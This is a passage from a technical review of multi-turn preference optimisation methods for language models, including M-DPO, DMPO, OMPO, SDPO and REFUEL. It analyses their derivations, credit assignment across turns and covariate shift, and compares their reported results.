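Luck does less harm when the rewards are close together. If every reward in the example were a tenth as large, A would win 50.5% of comparisons, and the best policy would also pick it 50.5% of the time. The sigmoid is nearly a straight line over small gaps, so it makes little difference whether we average over outcomes before or after applying it. Trajectory DPO is most at risk when a single reply from the user can decide whether the conversation succeeds. Xiong and colleagues also show that, with a probability of at least 90%, the luck term is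 at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the individual turns. If every outside response adds the same variance, this bound is twice as large for sixteen responses as for four.

Xiong and colleagues propose training a value network, using it to estimate the luck term by sampling, and including the estimate in the loss as a margin. This would be correct in principle, but it gives up much of DPO's simplicity. The value network does a similar job to the critic in PPO, and they accept that this makes the distinction between direct preference learning and reinforcement learning less clear. They left the method for future work.

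Luck also causes problems for reinforcement learning. *RTPO* (2026) points out that methods such as GRPO, which score a whole trajectory against a group average, mix the effect of one turn with the effects of the state before it and of whatever happened afterwards. In the laptop example, though, an algorithm that averages the rewards themselves would favour A given enough samples.

Another solution is to change what the labels mean. If labellers judged each reply by the outcome that was reasonable to expect when the model wrote it, a conversation's score would be the sum of $Q - V$ over its turns. This equals the sum of the implicit rewards, so the luck term would not appear. Researchers call this the regret model of preferences, and *From r to Q* notes that an earlier method, Contrastive Preference Learning, uses it to train policies directly in more general settings.

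It is uncertain whether people judge this way. A labeller would have to give the request for the error log full credit even after the user had given up. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether the wording of the question can steer people towards a chosen preference model. The wording had a relatively small effect when outcomes were deterministic. A version with random outcomes had only 10 people per condition.

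### M-DPO counts only the model's own words

Xiong and colleagues worked on mathematics problems that a model solves with the help of a Python interpreter, where the luck term is zero. Their multi-turn loss, M-DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{h} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h^w \mid s_h^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h^w \mid s_h^w)} - \beta \sum_{h} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h^l \mid s_h^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h^l \mid s_h^l)}\right)$$

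where $w$ marks the chosen trajectory and $l$ the rejected one. (The formula printed in their paper has the two the other way round, which would train the model towards the rejected one.)

The probability of the interpreter's output cancels out of the loss because it depends on the code, not on which model wrote it. This cancellation fails if a developer applies ordinary DPO to the full transcript, because the loss then includes the language model's own probabilities for the interpreter's text, which change during training. M-DPO therefore masks text the model didn't write, so the model still receives that text as context but the text adds nothing to the loss. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses the same kind of masking.

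The experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set covering fields such as algebra and number theory. Each model first learned from 510,000 worked solutions how to use the interpreter. It then went through three rounds of preference training, each with about 20,000 problems and 30 attempts per problem. The researchers paired a random attempt whose final answer was right with one whose answer was wrong. They discarded attempts that gave the right answer even though the code had failed, since the model had probably memorised the answer.

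To test the masking, they compared M-DPO with a version of DPO that was also iterative but treated the whole transcript, including the interpreter output, as one long answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, first on GSM8K and then on MATH.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO, outside text counted | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
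| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

M-DPO scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The smallest gap is about 15 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, which could be chance on its own, but all eight gaps favor M-DPO. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gap to the long, strange messages that badly written code produces. Without masking, DPO trains the model to predict these messages. A multi-turn version of KTO did almost as well as M-DPO.

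The choice of reference model mattered more than the masking. In the runs above, each round used the previous round's model as its reference. With the original reference kept throughout, Gemma-1.1 solved 79.9% of GSM8K instead of 83.9%, and 48.0% of MATH instead of 51.2%. Replacing the reference lets the policy move further from the original model every round, which in effect removes the fixed penalty from the objective. The best results therefore came from a procedure that no longer matches the objective from which M-DPO is derived. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this works because checking a final answer gives a more accurate reward than those available for general chat. The result may be a poor guide for conversations that people judge by impression.

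M-DPO also lowered the probability of chosen answers, as happens in single-turn DPO. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the model's reasoning collapsed within a few steps, which lower learning rates avoided. The team then added a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen trajectories. Midway through the third round, their log-probability was −126 instead of −166, but the GSM8K score fell from 83.9% to 81.7%. For a model fine-tuned for only 100 steps, the same term raised the score after one round from 57.8% to 61.0%. A lower probability for chosen answers is therefore not always a sign of a worse model.

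Preference training made correct solutions more frequent but did not enable the models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. When each model had more than 16 attempts per problem, the trained and untrained models solved about the same share of problems.

### Why DMPO treats the normalising term as an obstacle

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) state in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that the normalising term $Z(s)$ cannot cancel over several turns because it depends on the state. A survey, *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), repeats the claim, but M-DPO does cancel the term.

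The two derivations start from different formulas. Shi and colleagues apply the single-turn solution to the immediate reward $r$ of each turn:

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \beta \log Z(s_t)$$

Applying DPO's single-turn formula at each of four turns adds four $\log Z$ terms to each trajectory. The two trajectories share only their first state, so the first term cancels and three remain on each side. But the formula gives the best policy when nothing after the current turn counts.

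A policy that plans ahead uses $Q$, the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Each turn then contributes $V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$ in place of $\beta \log Z(s_t)$. Every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel within each trajectory before the two trajectories are compared. This also works for trajectories of different lengths, because the value of the final state is zero. If outside responses are random, the values no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is the luck term.

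Shi and colleagues avoid the obstacle by changing the constraint. Their method, DMPO, works with the state-action occupancy of a policy, $d^\pi(s,a)$, which measures how often the policy reaches a state $s$ and writes the reply $a$ there. It gives less weight to later turns through a discount $\gamma$. DMPO penalises the KL divergence between the occupancies of the policy and the reference model, and the solution is

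$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is now the same for all states and replies. A long trajectory still contains more copies of it than a short one, so DMPO divides each trajectory's total by its discounted length, which makes the copies cancel.

The chance of reaching a late state depends on every earlier reply. The log-ratio of the first reply therefore enters the calculation at every turn, and that of the last reply enters only once. Counting turns from $t = 0$, DMPO multiplies the log-ratio at turn $t$ of a trajectory with $T$ turns by

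$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

The table below compares the weights for four turns. The middle row applies the M-DPO argument to rewards and penalties that shrink by 10% each turn.

| Weights | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M-DPO argument, discount 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| DMPO, discount 0.9 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

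DMPO's weights fall even when there is almost no discount, to 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 in this case.

There may also be no policy that matches the occupancy formula, because the formula sets the frequency of each state-reply pair separately. A state contains the replies that led to it, so a model can write a good second reply more often in a given state only by reaching that state more often or writing other replies there less often. Shi and colleagues call DMPO a good approximation and admit that, in general, "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective" in dynamic multi-turn environments. The quoted claim is too strong for deterministic environments, where M-DPO's loss has the right optimum if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data.

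They tested DMPO on a simulated shopping website (WebShop), text-based elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and text-based household tasks (ALFWorld). Expert trajectories served as the chosen examples and a fine-tuned model's own attempts as the rejected ones. In the first test, the rejected attempts were noisy, with repeated actions or meaningless words. The table gives the average reward, out of a maximum of 1. "New" tasks are of a kind not used in training.

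| Task | Llama-2 7B, DPO | Llama-2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, by at most 0.025. The largest difference in the table is on familiar ALFWorld tasks, where DMPO scored 0.041 lower.

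The second test removed the noisy attempts and used only Llama-2. DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop, 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 0.617 on new ones. ETO, which repeatedly collects new attempts and trains on them with the DPO loss, came closest with 0.698, 0.685 and 0.611, so DMPO had a clear lead only on the familiar ScienceWorld tasks. Cleaner data improved DMPO's WebShop results by 5.2% and its ScienceWorld results by 11.3%, which is at least as much as the new loss had improved them.

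These gains may be unrelated to the normalising term. DPO's performance dropped quickly as the noisy rejected attempts got longer, while DMPO's held up. DMPO's length normalisation and lower weights on late turns can explain this difference. The discount results fit this explanation too, since a small $\gamma$, which nearly ignores late turns, worked best on noisy data and a larger one worked best on clean data. DMPO's weights would probably hurt performance in a task where the last turn decides the outcome.

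### OMPO and preferences that go in circles

M-DPO and DMPO both assume that each trajectory has a single score. Suppose instead that people prefer style A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 90% to 10%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to only the first two comparisons adds the two score gaps and predicts that A will beat C 99% of the time, but A actually wins only 10% of the time.

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) drops the single score and treats training as a game between two policies. Both start from the same prompt, and at each turn a judge gives the probability that one conversation so far is better than the other. Each policy is trained to win as many of these comparisons as it can. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no rival can beat on average. With the three circular styles, that policy uses each a third of the time.

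Their basic method, MPO, does not cancel the normalising term but replaces it with a guess. In each round, the new policy should satisfy

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_h \mid s_h)} = \eta\left(Q(s_h,a_h) - \frac{H-h+1}{2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $Q$ is now the expected number of comparisons won from turn $h$ to the end. The subtracted fraction is half the number of comparisons left, so a reply that only ties keeps its old probability. OMPO, the improved version, adds an optimistic step that uses the two most recent rounds to anticipate the opponent's next move. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the equilibrium then takes a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for MPO. In small artificial grid worlds, OMPO came very close after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000.

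Giving up the single score also changes which reply counts as best when outcomes are uncertain. In the laptop example, reply B wins 53% of comparisons between finished conversations. A game based on those comparisons therefore favours B, which is correct if the goal is to win as many comparisons as possible. A developer who wants the highest average reward will still see this choice as a mistake.

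For conversations, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds with a small preference model as the judge. GPT-4o mini then rated each turn from 1 to 10 on MT-bench-101, a test of multi-turn dialogue.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, whole conversations | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
| Step-DPO, from a shared history | 6.43 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
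| MPO | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| OMPO | same as MPO | 6.74 | 6.78 |

The untrained model scored 6.22, so training with DPO on whole conversations lowered its score considerably. Step-DPO is a fairer comparison for OMPO, since both methods compared replies that followed the same history. OMPO's best average is 0.22 higher than Step-DPO's. The experiment did not measure how often the judge's preferences were circular, so OMPO's lead may have another cause, such as training on numerical win rates instead of a winner and a loser.

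The experiment also left out most of the planning because, to save computation, Wu and colleagues estimated $Q$ from the current turn alone, which removes the effect of later user replies. Using the rest of the conversation helped slightly in the first two rounds and made little difference by the third. On mathematics, where answers are right or wrong and circular preferences should be rare, OMPO beat Step-DPO by 0.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH when both used the same judge.

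Shani and colleagues trained a model to teach a topic to a simulated student whose replies were unpredictable, using preference labels that compared whole conversations. Their algorithm seeks a Nash equilibrium and estimates how each of the teacher's replies affects the final comparison, averaged over the student's possible responses. It outperformed both single-turn methods and a multi-turn version of RLHF with a reward model. However, it is a reinforcement-learning algorithm and needs the sampling and value estimates that DPO was meant to avoid.

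Other researchers have mostly worked around the problem. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) describes a multi-turn extension of its method but implements only the single-turn version. *DRIFT* (2026) trains models to correct their answers over several turns, with a fixed message such as "Incorrect, please try again" in place of a user. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) applies a multi-turn form of DPO to assistants that ask users for missing details before calling a tool. The next state then depends on the user's answer, so the luck term will not generally be zero.

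## Should a preference cover a whole conversation, a part of it or one turn?

The multi-turn form of DPO adds up the log-ratios of the model's replies but does not specify where the comparison should begin and end. A developer can compare two whole conversations, two single replies to the same history, or two segments (runs of a few consecutive replies). A shorter comparison shows more precisely what went wrong, but it costs more to label and can leave out consequences that appear later.

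### One failed dinner, three labels

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help plan a dinner for six. The assistant first asks for the date and the budget. In its second reply, it proposes a menu with a walnut salad without asking about allergies. In its third, it writes a shopping list for that menu, and in its fourth, it correctly converts an oven temperature. After the shops have closed, the user remembers that one guest can't eat nuts. In a better conversation, the assistant asks about allergies in its second reply and proposes a menu without nuts in its third, and the dinner goes well.

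The table shows which replies in the failed conversation DPO would make less likely under each kind of label.

| Reply in the failed conversation | Whole conversation | Segment (replies 2–3) | Single turn (reply 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks for date and budget | less likely | no effect | no effect |
| 2. Proposes the walnut menu | less likely | less likely | less likely |
| 3. Lists the shopping | less likely | less likely | no effect |
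| 4. Converts the temperature | less likely | no effect | no effect |

The whole-conversation label counts against two good replies, although the effects on the first reply would cancel if both conversations opened with exactly the same words. The single-turn label leaves out the shopping list and may not favour the right reply. A labeller who sees only the two versions of reply 2 could easily prefer the menu, which is more useful at that moment than another question.

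### The price of precision

A whole-conversation label takes one judgment, and for many tasks a program can supply it by checking whether the attempt succeeded. Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO; Song et al., 2024) pairs a better trajectory with a worse one for the same task and sums the log-ratios for each, as M-DPO does. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun et al., 2025) describes this kind of feedback as stable but hardly able to show which part of a long interaction decided the outcome.

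When a preference covers a whole conversation, DPO gives every reply in a pair the same weight. In a failed conversation, it therefore penalizes a harmless oven temperature conversion as much as the mistaken suggestion of a menu with walnuts. Over many pairs, the updates on harmless replies tend to cancel, because temperature conversions appear about as often in successful conversations as in failed ones. So the error is mostly noise, and longer conversations need more pairs to average it out.

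A turn label needs two replies to the same history and some way of judging where each one leads. As before, let $Q$ be the value of a reply, including everything that follows it. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) states that ordinary DPO on single turns gives the best multi-turn policy if labels prefer one reply to another with probability $\sigma(Q_1 - Q_2)$. That would fix the laptop example from the previous section, because labels would favour asking for the error log 55% of the time, as the best policy does.

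Nobody observes $Q$ directly, so it is usually estimated with rollouts, in which the model continues the conversation from each reply and someone scores the ending. With one rollout per reply, asking for the log would look better only 25% of the time, because three users in four give up. With the average of four rollouts, that rises to 68%. But running four rollouts for each of two replies at each of ten turns requires 80 continuations of a single conversation.

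Gao and colleagues note that developers can usually run only a few rollouts per step, which makes turn-level labels noisy. Some actions are also useful only as a sequence. In their example of fetching an apple from a fridge, walking there, opening the door and taking the apple each achieve little alone. Gao and colleagues instead score groups of actions, and train on whole trajectories, groups and single steps together.

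Some developers avoid the extra work of looking ahead. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose developers turned a conversation with $n$ assistant replies into $n$ preference samples, each with the full history up to that point. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the competing answers. Such pairs can teach a model what a good next reply looks like, but not how that reply affects the rest of the conversation. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) does look ahead, using rollouts to judge single utterances. It forms a pair only when one utterance dominates the other across several measures of coaching quality.

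### How SDPO finds a segment

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, developed Segment-Level Direct Preference Optimization for SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations written by GPT-4-turbo. The model then talked to itself and to GPT-4o in new scenarios, and any conversation in which it scored below 7 out of 10 for reaching its goal became a possible rejected example. From there, the method has four steps:

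1. GPT-4o picks out the faulty turn, a reply that mattered for the goal and could have served the goal or the relationship better.
2. The model restarts the conversation just before that turn and finishes it five times. The researchers keep the version with the best goal score, using the relationship score to break ties, and discard the pair if this version is no better than the original.
3. GPT-4o selects the segment of the better conversation that accounts for its higher score, starting from the replaced turn.
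4. The researchers cut a segment of the same length from the failed conversation, starting at the faulty turn, and train on the two segments.

The loss is the same as M-DPO's, except that the sums cover only the model's replies within each segment, from turn $e$ to turn $f$.

The conference version of *SDPO* gives an example in which Isabelle wants to persuade Amara to go camping. In the failed conversation, her second reply makes a weak case for a nearby campsite, and she later settles for a hotel and scores 2. GPT-4o identifies that second reply as the error. In the best of the new versions, she accepts a day in the park but suggests trying one easy night outdoors, and scores 6. The chosen segment contains that suggestion, Amara's answer and Isabelle's next reply. "Chosen" only means better than the original here, since a score of 6 would still have counted as a failure under the threshold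 of 7.

The procedure produced 1,019 pairs. In 89% of them, the segment was three messages long, with two replies by the model and one by its partner in between, so most segments have only one more model reply than a single turn. GPT-4o located 30% of the faults in the model's first reply, where restarting just before the fault is almost the same as starting over.

Three of the paper's authors checked 40 pairs. On average, they judged GPT-4o's choice of faulty turn correct in 68% of cases, wrong in 5% and ambiguous in the rest. They judged its choice of segment correct in 63% and wrong in 4%. Most of the ambiguous choices looked reasonable to them, but they couldn't tell whether a better one existed.

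### Results on SOTOPIA

Ma and colleagues used the same failed conversations for ETO and DMPO, pairing them with new ones sampled from the beginning. Turn-level DPO used only the first differing reply in each SDPO pair. GPT-4o rated the test conversations for goal achievement, from 0 to 10, and for the relationship, from −5 to 5. Each cell gives the goal score, then the relationship score.

| Training | With itself | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o-mini |
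|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.81 / 3.05 | 7.53 / 2.78 | 7.18 / 2.59 |
| DPO, single turn | 7.95 / 3.28 | 7.80 / 2.97 | 7.32 / 2.70 |
| ETO, whole conversation | 8.29 / 3.39 | 8.02 / 3.03 | 7.38 / 2.56 |
| DMPO, whole conversation | 8.28 / 3.37 | 8.00 / 2.98 | 7.41 / 2.54 |
| SDPO, segment | 8.56 / 3.69 | 8.13 / 3.16 | 7.53 / 2.71 |

SDPO has the highest score in every column and also came first with a Mistral model. Its lead over ETO in goal score is 0.27 when the model talks to itself but only 0.11 when it talks to GPT-4o. In self-chat the partner has had the same training, which may make it easier to persuade. The results come from a single test run.

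Preferences over whole conversations gave better results than preferences over single turns in most of the table, but not on SOTOPIA's harder tasks. On those, turn-level DPO averaged 4.23 across goal and relationship scores, ahead of the whole-conversation methods ETO (4.20) and DMPO (4.11). SDPO, which applies preferences to segments of a conversation, scored highest at 4.44.

The experiment used GPT-4o to find the faults, select the segments, act as a partner in training and testing, and judge the results. Ma and colleagues chose the goal and relationship scores because GPT-4o's ratings on them agree closely with human ratings. Even so, SDPO received more help from GPT-4o than the competing methods did, because GPT-4o selected the replies SDPO was trained on.

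Ma and colleagues tracked the gap in probability between chosen and rejected segments during training. Turn-level DPO widened the gap for the first reply but had almost no influence on later replies, which is why a segment might do better than a turn. For example, a model trained this way can learn to suggest a trial night of camping without learning how to follow up when its partner shows interest.

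### Must the two segments be equally long?

Ma and colleagues argue that the normalising terms cancel only if both segments have the same number of replies. Their argument comes from DMPO's occupancy formula, which would count the first of two replies twice, but SDPO counts each reply once.

The values that M-DPO uses lead to the SDPO loss more directly. A reply's implicit reward under the best policy is $Q - V$, and adding these up over a segment gives

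$$\beta\sum_{t=e}^{f}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q(s_f,a_f) - V(s_e) - \text{luck within the segment}$$

Both segments start from the same state $s_e$, so $V(s_e)$ cancels even if their lengths differ. The comparison then depends on how promising each conversation looks at the end of its segment, minus the luck in the partner's messages along the way. A single turn contains none of these messages, a typical SDPO segment contains one, and a whole conversation contains all of them.

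This works only if the label reflects those prospects. SDPO uses the final score of one continuation, and choosing the best of five favours continuations in which the partner happened to be agreeable. Restarting at the faulty turn reduces the effect of luck on the comparison but doesn't remove it.

In the experiments, length did matter. The table gives goal scores in self-chat, with lengths in messages.

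| Rejected segment | Chosen segment | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| matches the chosen one | selected by GPT-4o | 8.56 |
| everything from the fault on | everything from the fault on | 8.19 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | training collapsed |

Ma and colleagues attribute the training failures to the leftover normalising terms, but the length of the rejected segment may be a simpler explanation. A longer rejected segment contains more text whose probability the loss can lower, and training broke down in both cases where the rejected side had a fixed, longer length. When the chosen segment was three times as long, the score was almost the same as for plain fine-tuning on the better conversations (7.76). *When and What to Teach* (2026), which trains web agents on trimmed trajectories, averages the log-probability over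 turns instead of summing it, so a longer trajectory does not automatically count for more.

Equal lengths also have a drawback, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, because the rejected segment may contain irrelevant or harmless turns and may end before the last fault. If the assistant in the dinner example had converted the temperature before writing the shopping list, training on a two-reply segment would have penalised the conversion and missed the walnuts on the list.

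### Playpen's comparison of turns and dialogues

Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *PLAYPEN*, compared whole-dialogue and single-turn preferences in word games that a program can score. In Taboo, for instance, one player describes a word without using certain forbidden words, and the other has to guess it. Horst and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models on successful games by many different language models. They then trained with DPO on one of two datasets:

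- 10,123 dialogue-level pairs, each with a successful and an unsuccessful attempt at the same game.
- About 87,600 turn-level pairs (their text rounds this to 86,000), each with two different replies to the same history, one of them from a successful game.

They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which sampled eight complete games for each starting position and gave each game a single score as its reward. The table gives the benchmark's overall score, which is the percentage of games played by the rules multiplied by the quality of play in those games. "Familiar" means new rounds of the games used in training.

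| Training | 8B, familiar | 8B, unseen games | 70B, familiar | 70B, unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.1 | 22.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then dialogue DPO | 32.3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then turn DPO | 33.3 | 21.0 | 38.7 | 50.7 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | not tested | not tested |

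Turn-level DPO beat dialogue-level DPO in all four columns, but it had more than eight times as many pairs, and both did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Horst and colleagues suspect that DPO lowered the probability of the chosen replies as well as the rejected ones. Also, every move in a successful game counts as good in their turn-level data, even a mistake that the player later corrects.

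The two kinds of pair seem to have taught different skills. The 70B model played 68% of familiar games by the rules after turn-level training and 52% after dialogue-level training. But in the games it played validly, its quality score was 57 after turn-level training and 70 after dialogue-level training. The 8B model showed the same pattern. A rule violation is visible in a single move, while a good strategy may only show over a whole game. The quality scores don't prove that the skills differ, because a model that fails on the hardest games is scored only on the easier ones.

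GRPO gained less than DPO on familiar games, but only GRPO improved the 8B model on unseen ones. Its advantage on unseen games can't come from finer credit assignment, because its reward was as coarse as a dialogue-level label. It may come from learning on games that the model had just played.

GRPO also preserved other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. On two general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the 8B model averaged 41.9 before training and 41.5 after GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average to 30.0, and DPO then lowered it further, to 26.6 with dialogue pairs or 29.0 with turn pairs. The instruction-following score fell from 76.9 to 67.3 after fine-tuning, and DPO then raised it a little, to 68.4 with dialogue pairs or 70.8 with turn pairs.

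### Long tasks and the 2026 case against whole trajectories

Experiments on agents that use websites and tools can test whether finer labels matter more as tasks get longer. On WebShop, where attempts averaged 6.8 steps, Putta and colleagues raised the success rate from 28.6% to 40.6% with trajectory-level DPO (a figure caption gives 37.5%). Step-level pairs added only 0.9 percentage points. On the restaurant-booking site OpenTable, where attempts averaged 13.9 steps, trajectory-level DPO reached 71.8% and the step-level method 81.7%. They attribute the larger gain to the longer task. But the step-level pairs also came from a tree search and a language model's ranking of possible actions, so the method had better information as well as finer labels.

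In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (September 2026) criticise trajectory-level DPO as too coarse because it gives every action the same supervision, regardless of what the action contributed. They instead match steps in the better trajectory with similar steps in the worse one, based on the action, the tool and the contents of the agent's memory, and apply a DPO loss to each matched pair of actions. They also add a fairness weighting, which reduces the influence of pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence.

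The test used a 7-billion-parameter agent that could search the web and run code. The table gives percentage accuracy on two sets of search questions, a set of general assistant tasks (GAIA) and a mathematics competition. Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO that applies the final reward to every step.

| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level DPO | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
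| With matched steps added | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
| With fairness weighting as well | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6 | 77.2 | 33.1 | 40.0 |

The second row gives results for the step-level loss without the fairness weighting, but only when added to trajectory-level DPO. Truong and colleagues did not train with matched steps alone, so their results show that the two levels work well together but do not show whether the step-level loss can replace the trajectory-level one. Although the stated aim was long tasks, training attempts had at most three turns, and no test was a conversation with a person.

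Matching similar steps from different trajectories also loses the shared history that makes turn-level DPO exact. The steps start from different states, whose values may not cancel. *From Utterance to Vividity* (2026) raises the same problem for subtitle translation, where later segments can't be compared fairly once the earlier text differs in style or topic.

### Turn-level credit in reinforcement learning

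Reinforcement learning can assign credit to a turn without forming pairs. *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, SWEET-RL, which trains a critic to score each step using information available only during training.

*TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) addresses tasks where a program can score every turn, and separates a turn's score from the credit it deserves. A turn can score well by leaving a correct answer unchanged, and a turn that brings no immediate improvement may make later success possible. The method rewards improvement on the best earlier score and penalises spoiling a correct answer. For some turns that bring no improvement, it samples alternatives from the same history and compares their scores, much as a turn-level preference does.

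An 8-billion-parameter model trained with one reward for the whole trajectory scored 56.6% on mathematics problems and 27.9% on coding problems. Using the raw score of each turn raised these results to 59.0% and 30.3%, and the full method raised them to 65.2% and 32.2%. All of these results rely on an answer checker or a test suite that can score every attempt. In the dinner conversation, no program could have marked down the walnut menu when the assistant proposed it, because the user had not yet mentioned the allergy.

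## Does training on recorded conversations carry over to live ones?

Training on recorded conversations carries over only partly to live ones, and it tends to carry over less as the number of turns grows. In a recording, another model (or an earlier version of the same one) wrote the replies in the history. In live use, the model has to continue from its own replies and the user's responses to them. This mismatch is called covariate shift.

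DPO's derivation gives the best policy for every possible conversation history, but the loss covers only the histories in the dataset, so a model can do well on those and badly on others. The 2023 dialogue experiment ran this risk because it trained only on the final replies of recorded conversations. Its test used single exchanges, which could not reveal the problem because they contain no earlier replies in which the model could make mistakes.

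### A better menu and a worse conversation

Suppose a developer trains the dinner assistant only on the final reply in each recorded conversation, where the menu is proposed. The recordings come from a careful assistant that asked about allergies in 90% of the conversations. The table gives invented figures for the model before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good menu if the history covers allergies | 70% | 90% |
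| Good menu if it does not | 30% | 20% |
| Model asks about allergies in its own conversations | 60% | 30% |
| **Good menus on recorded histories** | **66%** | **83%** |
| **Good menus in its own conversations** | **54%** | **41%** |

The final replies in the training data are mostly finished menus, so the model learns to produce one even early in a conversation and asks questions less often than it did before training. The preference pairs don't penalise this, because in nearly every recorded history another assistant has already asked the question. As a result, the model gains 17 points in a test on recorded histories but loses 13 with live users.

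The shift also builds up over a conversation. If each reply has a 5% chance of taking the conversation somewhere the recordings do not cover, and the conversation never returns, 81% of conversations are still within what the recordings cover by the start of the fifth turn, and 63% by the start of the tenth.

### REFUEL trains on the model's own conversations

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, propose a method called REFUEL that removes the recorded histories. It collects data in four steps:

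1. The current model holds a conversation of one to five turns with a simulated user, a second language model that plays the human.
2. The researchers return to a randomly chosen turn, where the model writes another reply to the same history and finishes the conversation again.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. The model trains on the difference between the scores, and the updated model collects the next round of data.

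Write $s$ for the shared history, $y$ and $y'$ for the two replies, $\tau$ and $\tau'$ for the finished conversations and $\pi_t$ for the model that produced them. In the notation used for DPO, the loss is

$$\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)} - \big[r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big]\right)^2$$

The first two terms are the margin between implicit rewards. IPO trains that margin towards a fixed value of one half, whereas REFUEL trains it towards the measured difference in reward.

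This target also accounts for luck in the final rewards, because a squared loss fits the average of its targets. The average gap between the final rewards equals the gap in $Q$, the expected reward that follows each reply. In the laptop example, asking for the error log earns 3.2 more than general advice a quarter of the time and 0.8 less otherwise, an average gain of 0.2. With a beta of 1, REFUEL would therefore ask for the log 55% of the time, as the best policy does, whereas DPO on whole conversations settled at 47%. REFUEL does need a reward model that gives numerical scores, which DPO was designed to avoid, but it doesn't need a critic.

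Gao and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds of training on conversations of $H$ turns, the best of the models so far falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most the order of

$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s\,C_y\,\varepsilon}$$

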